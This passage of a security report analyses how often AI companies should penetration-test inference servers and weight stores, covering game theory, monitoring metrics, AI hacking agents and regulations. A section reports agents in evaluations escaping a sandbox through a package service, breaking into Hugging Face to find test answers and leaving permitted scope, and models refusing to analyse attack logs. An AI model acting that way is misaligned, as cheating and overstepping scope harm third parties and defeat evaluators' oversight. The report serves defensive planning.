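The evidence is mixed on whether fast attacks are becoming more common. Rapid7 (2026), another security vendor, counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of 7 or more that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Garrity found that about 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025.

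On either account, penetration tests come too late to deal with published flaws. With annual tests, the average time before a flaw is first tested for is six months, more than twice Garrity's median. Quarterly tests reduce this to about 46 days, but they can't help with flaws that attackers use before publication. A company should scan frequently for published flaws and patch them within days. It can then base the interval between expert tests on the problems that no database lists, such as a missing key, a forgotten server or a password that gives too much access.

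Garrity gives no separate timing for inference servers, but 28 of the 495 flaws were in AI products, including gateways and tools for spreading work across machines. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines as bait, and attackers broke into some of them through two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications. They took credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed software to mine cryptocurrency and tried to reach other machines. Neither flaw was on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, so a company that used only that list to decide what to patch first could have left both open.

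An attacker who finds a server without a password doesn't need a flaw at all, and Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy had visitors within hours.

### When testing pays

Waiting for an attack to reveal a weakness is a poor policy for model weights, because the first successful attack may take everything worth stealing. Böhme and Moore (2010) model an attacker who always goes for the weakest link and a defender who isn't sure which link that is. In their model, the defender may do best to leave some protections out, see where the attacker gets in, and repair that point afterwards. This can make sense for a shop that loses a little money to each fraud.

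A penetration test can reveal the weak link without the loss an attack would cause. In the model, the option to buy tests almost always increases the benefit from each dollar of security spending. Once the defender has started testing, it is best to continue until the system is secure. So if the last days of a two-week engagement are still producing serious findings, the company should extend it. A live system won't stay secure for long, though, because the company keeps changing it.

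The attacker in this model doesn't respond to the defender's choices. In *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008) argue that such methods are incomplete because hackers change their strategies when a firm changes its defences. They propose game theory instead.

### Why a predictable schedule helps an attacker

In *FlipIt* (2013), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues analyse a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can move at any time to take control, at a cost. Neither can see who is in control until they move. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus their average cost of moving per unit of time.

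Suppose an attacker and a defender each take control of a system once a month. If both keep to a fixed schedule and neither knows the other's dates, each has control half the time. But if the attacker learns that the defender replaces all passwords on the first of the month, the attacker can steal the new ones on the second and have access for almost the whole month. Oakley and Oprea (2019) point out that an intruder may learn such dates from the system itself, for instance by checking when someone last changed the keys or refreshed a machine.

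The defender can remove this advantage by moving at random times, with gaps drawn from an exponential distribution, so that the attacker can't use the date of the last move to predict the next. The attacker's best response is then to move at regular intervals, whatever they have learned. If both still move once a month on average, the defender has control about 37 per cent of the time, which is much better than almost none but worse than the 50 per cent available against an attacker who knows nothing. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that regular moves beat random ones made at the same average rate when neither player learns during the game.

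In numerical experiments, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time after each move and then adding a random delay. If each move takes few enough resources, the defender can move so often that the attacker gives up.

*Defending against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) applies the FlipIt game to password resets, key rotation, refreshing virtual machines and cloud auditing. The game fits penetration tests less well, because a test doesn't remove an intruder or change a password. It also understates the harm from stolen weights, because a defender who regains control of an inference server after a month can't take back a copy that has already left.

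An intruder who has read the test calendar can stay quiet during the two weeks of testing, or become more active in the hope that defenders will blame the testers for the alarms. Staff who know the date may tighten security before the test and relax afterwards.

For quarterly tests, a company could wait six weeks after each test and then add a random delay averaging seven weeks, with an upper limit so that no gap becomes too long. Irregular gaps leave some flaws undiscovered for longer, but the effect is small enough to accept in return for hiding the test date. In the earlier example with weekly scans, the average number of undiscovered flaws would rise from 2.9 to about 3.0. The testers would have to be available at short notice, and only a few managers should know when they are coming.

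### Checking for an intruder

*Are We Compromised?* (Pham and Cid, 2012) extends FlipIt by letting a player check who is in control before paying for a move to take it back. Checking first is always worthwhile if it costs no more than a quarter as much as a move, and never worthwhile if it costs as much as a move or more. If replacing every key and rebuilding every server costs the company $40,000, checking first is worthwhile at $10,000 or less. Between $10,000 and $40,000, the answer depends on how often the attacker moves.

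The basic version of the model assumes that a check always gives the right answer, but a skilled intruder may hide from it. If software can rebuild a server from a clean copy in minutes, it is simpler to do so on a schedule without checking.

Penetration testers are well placed to look for earlier intruders because they examine the same machines and look for the same openings. Kutscher reports that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but 122 days in espionage cases. Some intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, and Kutscher warns that companies that keep logs for only 90 days can't see how such intruders got in. A company that checks once a year but keeps logs for 90 days has records for only about a quarter of the period it is checking, so it should keep logs for at least as long as the gap between checks.

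Even frequent checks would miss a theft that takes only hours or days, so the company would need continuous monitoring to notice it in time.

### Events that should trigger a test

If a company switches to a new serving package the day after its annual test, and the switch introduces six flaws, all six will remain for a year. With p at 0.5, an average of three will remain for at least two years. Testing the new package before launch would probably have found about three of the six.

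Some changes should therefore lead to a test whatever the date:

| Event | What has changed | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New serving stack | New code, default settings and management functions close to the weights | The new software directly, from several places inside the network, before launch |
| New data centre or cloud provider | New hardware, neighbours and technicians | Separation from other customers, physical entry, and outbound limits |
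| New partner with access | Another set of accounts, and perhaps another copy of the weights | What the partner's credentials open, and the partner's site if it holds a copy |
| More capable model | The value of the weights, and so the attackers they attract | The existing system again, with testers imitating a stronger attacker |
| Security incident | What the company knows about its own weaknesses | The route the intruder used, and similar routes elsewhere |

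A more capable model may run on the same machines as the old one. The company hasn't added any flaws, but a test that imitated an OC3 attacker may no longer be enough if the new model would interest a state. The company should arrange a test that imitates a stronger attacker before release, when it can still delay the launch.

An incident also shows that earlier tests missed something, so the company should lower its estimate of p for that kind of flaw. If an intruder got in through an internal service that had no password, and four tests had failed to report it, the next team should look for every such service. Testing can begin once the company has contained the intruder, since testers working earlier could destroy evidence or confuse the investigators.

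A company can't order a full test for every software update. As a practical rule, experts should test the new part when an update adds a system, account or connection through which someone could reach the weights or the inference servers. After other updates, the company can rerun the attacks that worked in earlier tests, mostly by software, and leave the rest for the next scheduled test. Small updates sometimes reopen old flaws, and a rerun can catch them with little effort.

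### Repair and retest deadlines

Gekker and colleagues suggest that a red-teaming specification should set repair deadlines by severity, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones. They don't derive these numbers from data, and they note that enforcement will depend on a company's own policies or on regulators.

Two weeks is slow for a published flaw that attackers are already using. Garrity describes a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, that recommends patching in as little as three days when factors such as known exploitation or public exposure make a flaw especially risky. Many organisations take far longer than either deadline. According to Tenable (2026), which sells vulnerability-management software, Verizon's latest annual breach report shows that organisations now take longer to patch flaws known to be under attack.

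Sometimes there is no patch, as with the SGLang flaws of 30 July. A company can then set one deadline for blocking the attack and another for the permanent repair. For example, it might allow three days to close the network route to the SGLang servers and two weeks to set keys and check every machine.

The deadlines should run from the day the testers find the flaw. Testers often deliver a written report weeks after they finish, and if engineers first learn of an urgent flaw from that report, the system stays exposed for those extra weeks. The contract can require testers to report urgent flaws on the day they find them.

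Gekker and colleagues also call for retests to verify that repairs work. In the interval model, if one repair in five fails unnoticed, the average number of undiscovered flaws under annual testing rises from 18 to about 24, because each failed repair goes undiscovered for at least another year. A retest soon after the repair would take a few days and avoid most of this increase.

The retest should include variations on the original attack, because engineers may block the exact request the testers sent without fixing the underlying mistake. A tester who repeats only the original attack would pass such a repair. Oligo similarly found that SGLang's fixes for its open messaging channels were incomplete.

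Some findings call for a redesign instead of another patch, and Gekker and colleagues want the specification to define which ones. It could reasonably require a redesign when testers have found the same kind of flaw in several places or have got past two successive repairs. For example, if testers keep finding inference servers that accept commands from anywhere on the private network, the company should move its inference servers to a separate network that the build system and staff laptops can't reach. That will take longer than four weeks, so the company also needs a temporary block and a date for testing the new design.

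## Continuous monitoring and automated testing compared with periodic tests

Companies that can't afford constant expert testing often buy something described as "continuous" to cover the months between tests. The word can refer to monitoring, which looks for signs of an attack, or to automated testing, which looks for ways to break in.

The company in the earlier example runs SGLang servers that accept commands without a key from any machine on the private network. Monitoring might raise an alarm when a thief connects from the build system and starts copying the weights, but there is nothing to detect until someone uses that route. A tester could find the route months before the thief does, but wouldn't learn whether someone had already used it.

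### Gaps in monitoring and gaps in testing

Monitoring depends on accurate records. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe finding, while building their decoy, that the standard way of connecting a container to a network silently replaces each visitor's address with that of the container's gateway. The log looks complete, but every entry has the same wrong address. Serving software usually runs in containers too, so after a theft an investigator might be unable to tell which machine the thief had used. A tester can check for this in minutes by connecting from a known machine and looking for its address in the log.

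Some thefts leave nothing for monitoring to record. For example, a device on the link between processor and accelerator, as in the Hermes demonstration, copies traffic without altering it. Other thefts, such as an engineer copying a checkpoint, look like ordinary work.

A penetration test covers only the systems in its scope and the attacks the testers think of, and its findings describe those systems as they were during the test. If an engineer removes a key from an SGLang server the following week, the report is out of date, and the next test may be months away.

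Configuration checks can catch that kind of change. Software compares every machine's settings with a list of rules, such as "each SGLang server must have both an ordinary key and an administrator's key", and reports any machine that breaks a rule, even if no one has attacked it. In the example, it would have reported the missing keys on the first day if someone had written that rule. Gekker and colleagues expect that tools to verify access controls on model weights and detect misconfigured infrastructure will be feasible soon, but they list continuous monitoring for vulnerabilities among the longer-term goals.

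### How a test measures monitoring

To judge its monitoring, a company needs attacks whose steps and times it knows, and penetration testers can supply them by keeping a precise record of what they do. Counting alarms isn't enough, because a month without alarms may mean that there were no attacks or that the monitoring missed them.

Suppose the diary lists 20 steps. The company's systems recorded 16 of them, eight raised an alarm, and staff acted on five of the alarms. The share of steps detected is 8/20, or 40 per cent, but the other numbers are more useful for deciding what to fix. The four unrecorded steps need new logging. The eight that were recorded but raised no alarm need new detection rules. The three ignored alarms suggest that staff are overworked or receive too many false alarms.

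Twenty steps is a small sample. Even if they fairly represented real attacks, a result of 40 per cent would be consistent with a true rate from about 22 to 61 per cent. A company's improvement from 40 to 50 per cent between two tests may therefore be due to chance.

Time to detection is the time from the start of an attack step to its alarm. Undetected steps have no detection time, and a median that leaves them out makes the defenders look faster than they are. The report should therefore give the number of missed steps next to the median. It should also give the time until somebody stopped the attack, because an alarm alone doesn't stop a theft. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief needs about 17 hours to send a 62.5-gigabyte compressed copy of the weights. Defenders who get an alarm after three hours and cut the connection five hours later would stop this theft. At 10 megabytes per second,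 the transfer would finish in less than two hours, before the alarm.

Monitoring can have a low detection rate per step and still be likely to catch an attack. If an attack has five steps and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 92 per cent. The steps of a real attack aren't independent, though. An intruder who has found a part of the network with no logging may carry out all five there, and an alarm on the last step may come after the weights have been stolen.

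False alarms limit how many real alarms staff act on. If software examines 5 million events a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff receive 500 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them takes 83 hours, which is a full day's work for about ten people. A company may therefore detect more attacks after switching off its worst detection rules.

Gekker and colleagues favour purple-team exercises for assessing AI companies, because defenders can learn from each attack immediately. But response times aren't realistic when defenders expect an attack, so companies also need some unannounced tests.

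### The continuous methods

The table compares six methods that companies can run all year. Its entries are general judgements, since costs and error rates vary greatly between companies.

| Method | Main cost | False alarms | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration checks | Writing and updating the rules | Few with exact rules, many with generic ones | Faults for which nobody has written a rule |
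| Attack simulation | Software, and staff to act on the results | Few, but simulated attacks can hide real ones | Routes that aren't on its list |
| Standing red team | Specialists' salaries all year | Few, since people check their own findings | Assumptions the team shares with the company |
| Bug bounty | Prizes, and time to read reports | Very many | Systems that outsiders can't reach |
| Query monitoring | Storing and analysing customers' traffic | Honest customers with unusual habits | Copying spread thinly over many accounts |
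| Decoys | A little setup and upkeep | Very few | Intruders who never touch one |

Attack simulation, with software such as Atomic Red Team, is mainly useful for catching defences that have stopped working. An engineer might change the format of a log and unknowingly disable every alarm that relies on it. A daily simulation would reveal this within a day, but with only an annual test the alarms might stay broken for most of a year.

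A standing red team is a group of employees who attack their own company's systems all year. They can pursue a difficult line of attack for months and can examine a new serving package in the week it arrives. After a few years, however, they may make the same assumptions as the engineers who built the system. They also report to managers who may not welcome bad news.

AI has changed the economics of bug bounties. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that, over the long term, about 15 per cent of submissions to the bounty programme for cURL, a networking tool used by billions of devices, were valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5 per cent as people sent in AI-written reports, most of them obviously made up. The maintainers then had to read about 20 reports to find a real flaw, up from about seven. New submission forms, attempts to detect AI-written text and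 reputation systems didn't help, so the project stopped paying bounties in early 2026. People can still report flaws, and the number of reports doesn't seem to have fallen.

The same source also reports a better result at Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and identified 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. The figure counts fixes rather than raw reports, so it doesn't show how many false findings Mozilla's engineers had to discard. Still, the two cases suggest that AI is far more useful to a company that runs a good model on its own code than to one that pays outsiders for what their models find.

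**Query monitoring.** To detect extraction, software looks for patterns across customers' queries and accounts, such as the shared payment methods and coordinated timing that Anthropic reported. Gekker and colleagues still treat query monitoring as a research topic, along with returning less detailed answers and adding noise to them. Detection is difficult partly because fraudulent accounts are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 3,500 are fraudulent, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would produce about 3,150 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about three in four flagged accounts would be honest. The company would need more evidence, such as links between accounts, before it banned anyone.

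**Decoys.** A false registry key or dummy checkpoint inside the serving network has no legitimate use, so almost any attempt to use it deserves an investigation. Hammouchi and Lenzini designed their decoy to link a planted key to its first use. They also scanned requests for suspicious structure, such as embedded code, as well as for the signatures of known flaws. The structural scan caught the credential-collecting program sent to their LiteLLM decoy, which matched no single published flaw at the time. A company could scan requests to its real gateway the same way, but it would get more false alarms because some customers legitimately send code to a language model.

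### The ARTEMIS trial

Until recently, continuous testing was limited mainly because software could repeat known attacks but couldn't work out new ones. AI agents have changed this. In a 2025 contest in cryptography and reverse engineering, four AI agents solved 19 of 20 problems and the best finished in the top 5 per cent of teams, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. In a harder contest, where many problems required interacting with other machines, the best agent solved only 20 of 62. Contest problems also have known solutions, which a real network doesn't.

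*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten security professionals and a set of AI agents tested the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work. They had built one of the agent systems, ARTEMIS, which has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other models, up to eight at a time in this trial. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

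Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity, with 8 severity points for a critical flaw and 1 for an informative finding. Testers got more credit for exploiting a flaw than for confirming it existed.

| Tester | Valid findings | Share of submissions valid | Score | Running cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
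| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 | – |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | – |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and cost about as much per hour as a professional. The abstract also cites a cost of $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, but that figure is for the cheaper version, which came seventh.

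Neither figure includes supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. At $60 an hour, the professionals' 69 valid findings, including duplicates, cost about $87 each. The nine from the better version of ARTEMIS cost about $66 each over the ten hours that counted, but adding one $60-an-hour observer doubles this to about $132. A company could reduce the difference by having one person watch several agents, though each would then get less attention. It could also save more than these figures show if it would otherwise hire a consultancy, which charges more than it pays its testers.

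Most of the professionals submitted no false findings. ARTEMIS made mistakes such as reporting successful logins when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, but ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same software and moved on. In another case, the professionals gave up because their browsers would not open an old server's management page, but ARTEMIS found the flaw with a command-line tool.

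The researchers then chose four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed and gave its GPT-5 version hints about them. It found each one with at least one level of hint, which suggests that it was worse at recognising promising leads than at exploiting them. A human tester who reads an agent's notes and tells it where to look again might therefore improve the results considerably.

The professionals' results are also the study's best evidence for changing testers. Together they found 49 different flaws, but none of them found more than 13. Two flaws appeared in most of their reports, and most of the others appeared in only one or two. A company that ran the same agent every night might keep finding the same flaws, while a new person could still find another in a day.

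The university's IT team knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether the agents could have avoided detection. Ten hours is short compared with the usual one or two weeks, and the sample was too small for firm statistical comparisons. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at this work.

### Newer models on simulated networks

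The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by AISI, describes one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, and there are no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms.

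In December 2026, AISI reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range has separate corporate, management and research systems, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that blocks attacks on individual machines. AISI didn't plant a route for the models to find, and told them only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research network.

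| Range | Model | Result | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 of 32 steps | About $85 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average of 22 steps | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Completed 6 of 10 attempts | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | – |
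| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Solved every run it completed | Median of $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 attempts | Median of $168 |

AISI's earlier account of the range reports the first Mythos Preview result and the Opus average, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the later Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 results. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, which also reports that AISI had expected the range to withstand every model released in 2026.

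At these prices, a company could let an agent search a copy of its serving network every week for less than $10,000 a year, excluding the cost of having people check the results. The agent might also find mistakes in the copy that its designers had missed. On Zero Energy, a wrongly configured router let the model reach protected services without breaking into the machines in front of them. AISI hadn't intended to leave that opening, and security specialists had designed and reviewed the network.

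The results are much less informative about monitoring because Zero Energy had no security team, human or automated, to respond to an attack. AISI had also switched off one of Windows's stronger protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's warning that the results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

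Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives another reason for doubt. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. It scored 52 per cent on evading detection, almost the same as the older model's 51. A company that tested its monitoring only with such an agent could overestimate how well it works, because a quieter human attacker might set off fewer alarms. Irregular also says that Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's results, since the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

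Some field evidence is consistent with the simulations. AISI describes a model that found a way for an ordinary user of a shared computing system to reach other users' workloads and data without the victims doing anything. The route had five steps. AISI's engineers could follow it but called it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000, not counting the engineers' time. A company faces a similar problem when many staff run jobs on the same cluster as its inference servers. However, this is only one success, and it doesn't show how often such a search would find nothing.

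Attackers will be able to buy the same searches. AISI found that the leading models with downloadable weights were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, and estimated that running one of them, GLM-5.2, through the 32-step range cost $46. Help Net Security reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours, monitor continuously, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

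### When automated attackers leave their scope

A human penetration tester who breaks into the wrong company may go to prison, a reason to be careful that an AI agent doesn't have. In 2026, several agents attacked outside organisations during capability evaluations, in which a developer or institute measures how well a model can attack. These evaluations weren't penetration tests of serving systems, and the evaluators had often weakened the models' refusals on purpose to see what the models could do.

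The most serious case was the breach of Hugging Face in July. According to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of problems that involve turning software flaws into working attacks. The test environment was supposed to be isolated except for an internal service that let the agents install software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get onto the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test and broke into its production database. Hugging Face said the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

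The agents also got into a customer's test environment on Modal, a cloud platform. Jingxuan He, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped develop ExploitGym, told Doan and Anderson (*Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*) that whoever set up that environment had left it open to anyone on the internet. His team had expected models to cheat and had built a way to detect it. He said that in earlier cases the models had stayed within the sandbox and the files provided.

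Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out unusual events from routine activity, raised the first alert. When staff then asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the models' safety rules blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the leaked credentials inside the company. Any company that plans to use AI in an investigation should check beforehand whether its chosen model will analyse attack logs, and it can use logs from a penetration test to do this.

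In an evaluation that began on 25 July, AISI told agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems that they couldn't. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 events in which models went outside the permitted scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest a model or models from another company. AISI stresses that no model escaped from a sandbox, since it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the providers' filters for cyberattacks. That makes the case more relevant to penetration testing, where an agent may also have internet access and a written list of forbidden targets. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI also tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in cyber evaluations, and that all five tried to get around the rules, some by doing things the rules explicitly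 prohibited.

ARTEMIS stayed within its scope, but that is weak evidence of safety. If half of all runs went wrong, two clean runs would still happen a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues also took more precautions than a company might keep up all year. Besides two human observers, they had three independent ways to stop the agent: ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection.

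An agent that tests a live serving system is more dangerous than the agents in these evaluations because it needs a route to real machines and perhaps a real employee's credentials. Someone could then reach the weights from the agent's machine, which puts it in scope under the rule given earlier, so the company has to protect and test it too.

The company should enforce the scope with network rules on equipment that the agent can't control, because a written scope isn't enough to contain such an agent. The rules should cover every exception, including software downloads, since OpenAI's agents got out through such an exception. A fixed set of packages copied in beforehand would be safer than a live connection to a package service. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a temporary identity that gives access only to what its task requires, so a hijacked or misbehaving agent can do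 less damage. They also warn against relying on one AI agent to approve another's actions, because models trained on similar data are likely to miss the same problems.

For most companies, it makes sense to let agents search freely only on an isolated copy of the serving system that holds a dummy file instead of the real weights. People can then check the promising attack routes the agents find in the copy against the production system. This would miss some faults that exist only on the live system, as tests on staging copies generally do, but software that repeats a fixed list of harmless checks can run in production with much less risk than agents can.

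### Resident inspectors or visiting testers

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments run red-team exercises at leading AI companies, using intelligence about real attackers. They add that running these attacks continuously or near-continuously "may prove more valuable than periodic engagements". As a possible model, they point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which places at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site.

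They give the idea only a sentence and a footnote, but the case for it is easy to reconstruct. A serving system can change every week, while a visiting team sees it for two weeks a year and spends some of that time learning how it works. Resident testers would already know the system. They could test the new serving package on the day it launches and see how staff handle an alarm at three in the morning. They would also have no set test date that an intruder could learn or managers could prepare for.

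The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect, because NRC inspectors observe and check a reactor but don't try to sabotage it. A resident at an AI company could do much of the same work without attacking anything, by reading logs, checking who can open the weight store and asking why a repair is late. Continuous attacks would be a separate and riskier job. The NRC also still makes periodic visits alongside its resident programme, so it is a better precedent for adding residents than for replacing visiting testers.

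One argument against relying on residents is that they may lose their independence. People who work alongside engineers for years may become reluctant to write a damaging report about them. Gekker and colleagues recognise this danger in their auditing proposals, which include rotating assessors and separating those who audit a company from those who advise it. Rotation helps, but each new resident has to learn the system again, which loses part of the advantage of using residents.

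A visiting team also brings different habits. The ARTEMIS trial suggests that this matters a lot, since most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. Two in-house testers would probably find many more flaws in a year than in ten hours, but their habits could still lead them to miss some that others would find.

The shortage of experts is another reason to keep periodic exercises. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden tampering in AI models, proposes that the US government fund such exercises. It notes that people skilled at breaking into infrastructure usually don't know how to attack machine-learning systems, while specialists in machine-learning security may lack the skills of state hackers. A government could plausibly assemble both kinds of expert for a few weeks and send them from one company to the next. Stationing a team permanently at each company would take many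 more experts. The proposal would start with a pilot at one or two volunteer companies, keep detailed results secret, and share anonymized lessons with other companies.

Periodic tests also expose the service to less risk. Suppose each day of expert attacks on live servers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. Ten days of attacks a year would give a 1 per cent chance of at least one outage, while 250 days would give about 22 per cent. The company can have engineers ready to restore the service during a two-week test, but it can't keep them on standby all year just for testing.

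No study has compared resident testers with visiting ones at an AI company, so Gekker and colleagues hedge their claim. Their commercial interest is less of a concern here than in their advice on elite red-teaming, because they say government testers could do better than commercial ones. However, Irregular also sells its services to governments. In the same chapter, they propose complementing periodic outside audits with continuous checks that security controls are working, which is easier to defend than replacing the audits. A resident tester could also make a visiting team's two weeks more productive by telling it what had changed since the last visit and which alarms the staff had learned to ignore.

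## What standards and laws require

Existing rules mostly call for periodic tests rather than a permanent team of testers. The rules with firm deadlines come from card payments, finance and government cloud computing, and none of them mentions model weights. An AI company could comply with every rule that applies to it without having testers try to steal its model.

PCI DSS is the payment-card industry's security standard, which card companies enforce through contracts. Part 500 is New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms, and DORA (the Digital Operational Resilience Act) is the EU's. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, takes its controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The catalogue's penetration testing control, CA-8, has blanks for the frequency and the systems to be tested.

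| Rule | Who must comply | Minimum interval | Required scope | Who may test | AI-specific threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 11.4 | Organisations that handle card data | 12 months, and after significant changes; six months for the barriers around service providers' card data | Systems that handle card data, from inside and outside | Qualified staff or outsiders, if independent | Not named |
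| Part 500 | Financial firms licensed in New York | One year | The firm's information systems, from inside and outside | A qualified internal or external party | Not named |
| DORA, ordinary tests | EU financial firms, except the smallest | One year | Systems behind critical or important functions | Independent staff or outsiders | Not named |
| DORA, threat-led tests | Firms that regulators select | Normally three years | Live systems behind several or all critical functions | Outsiders at least every third time, and always for major banks | Not named |
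| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US federal agencies | One year | The approved service, including the separation between customers | An accredited independent assessor | Not named |
| NIST CA-8 | High-impact federal systems, and anyone who adopts it | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Independent testers for high-impact federal systems; otherwise the organisation decides | Not named |

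### Card payments

PCI DSS has the most detailed testing requirements. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* reproduces the requirement that a company test from inside its network at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change. WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* gives the same requirement for tests from outside. Employees may do the testing if they are independent of the people whose work they test, and they don't need the card industry's assessor qualifications. Strike's *PCI DSS penetration testing* adds that testers must repeat the test after repairs.

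The company writes its own test method, but the standard sets the minimum it must cover. An earlier edition of the requirement, reproduced by Cloudaware, lists tests of applications and networks, checks on the barriers that keep other systems out of scope, and a review of threats from the past 12 months.

PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, says service providers must test those barriers more often, at least every six months and after any change to how the barriers work, so that they stay effective in complex or frequently changing environments. According to another PCI SSC answer, the interval was shortened from a year in 2018, and the first six-monthly test was due by that August.

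If the company in the earlier example charges its customers by card, PCI DSS covers its billing system and anything connected to it. Inference servers that are properly separated from billing are out of scope, so the company can pass every year while its SGLang servers accept commands without a key. The six-monthly test confirms that nobody can get from the inference servers to the card numbers, but the standard doesn't require testing whether an intruder in the billing system could get to the weights.

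The rule's structure would still suit model weights well. A company could draw a boundary around its weight stores and inference servers, test the barriers every six months and after each change, and test everything inside once a year.

### New York's change from monitoring to testing

New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), has tried both a flexible rule and a fixed one. When it first proposed Part 500, some firms complained that the rule was too prescriptive. The *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR* records that NYDFS then revised several sections, including the one on penetration testing, to tie them more clearly to each firm's risk assessment.

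NYSBA, the state's bar association, summarises the resulting rule as requiring "continuous monitoring or periodic Penetration Testing and vulnerability assessments". The fuller text in Proteus Cyber's *Section 500.05* required an annual penetration test only if a firm lacked effective continuous monitoring or another way to detect changes that might create vulnerabilities.

The rule treated monitoring and testing as substitutes, although each finds problems that the other misses. The monitoring also had to be "effective", which a firm that never staged an attack would have struggled to prove.

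The department removed the choice in 2023, and *Section 500.5* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations now requires automated scans as well as penetration tests from inside and outside the system at least once a year. NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) defines penetration testing as attempting to "circumvent or defeat the security features" of a system, so a scan that only lists known flaws isn't enough. ComplianceForge, which sells compliance documents, says the last of the amendment's requirements took effect in November 2025.

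ComplianceForge points out that firms covered by Part 500 have to assess their suppliers and set minimum security practices for them. An AI company that sells to New York banks may therefore find testing requirements in its contracts, even though the regulation doesn't cover it directly. Those contracts will probably protect the banks' data, which is in the prompts and logs, rather than the model.

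### Annual tests and rarer, deeper ones

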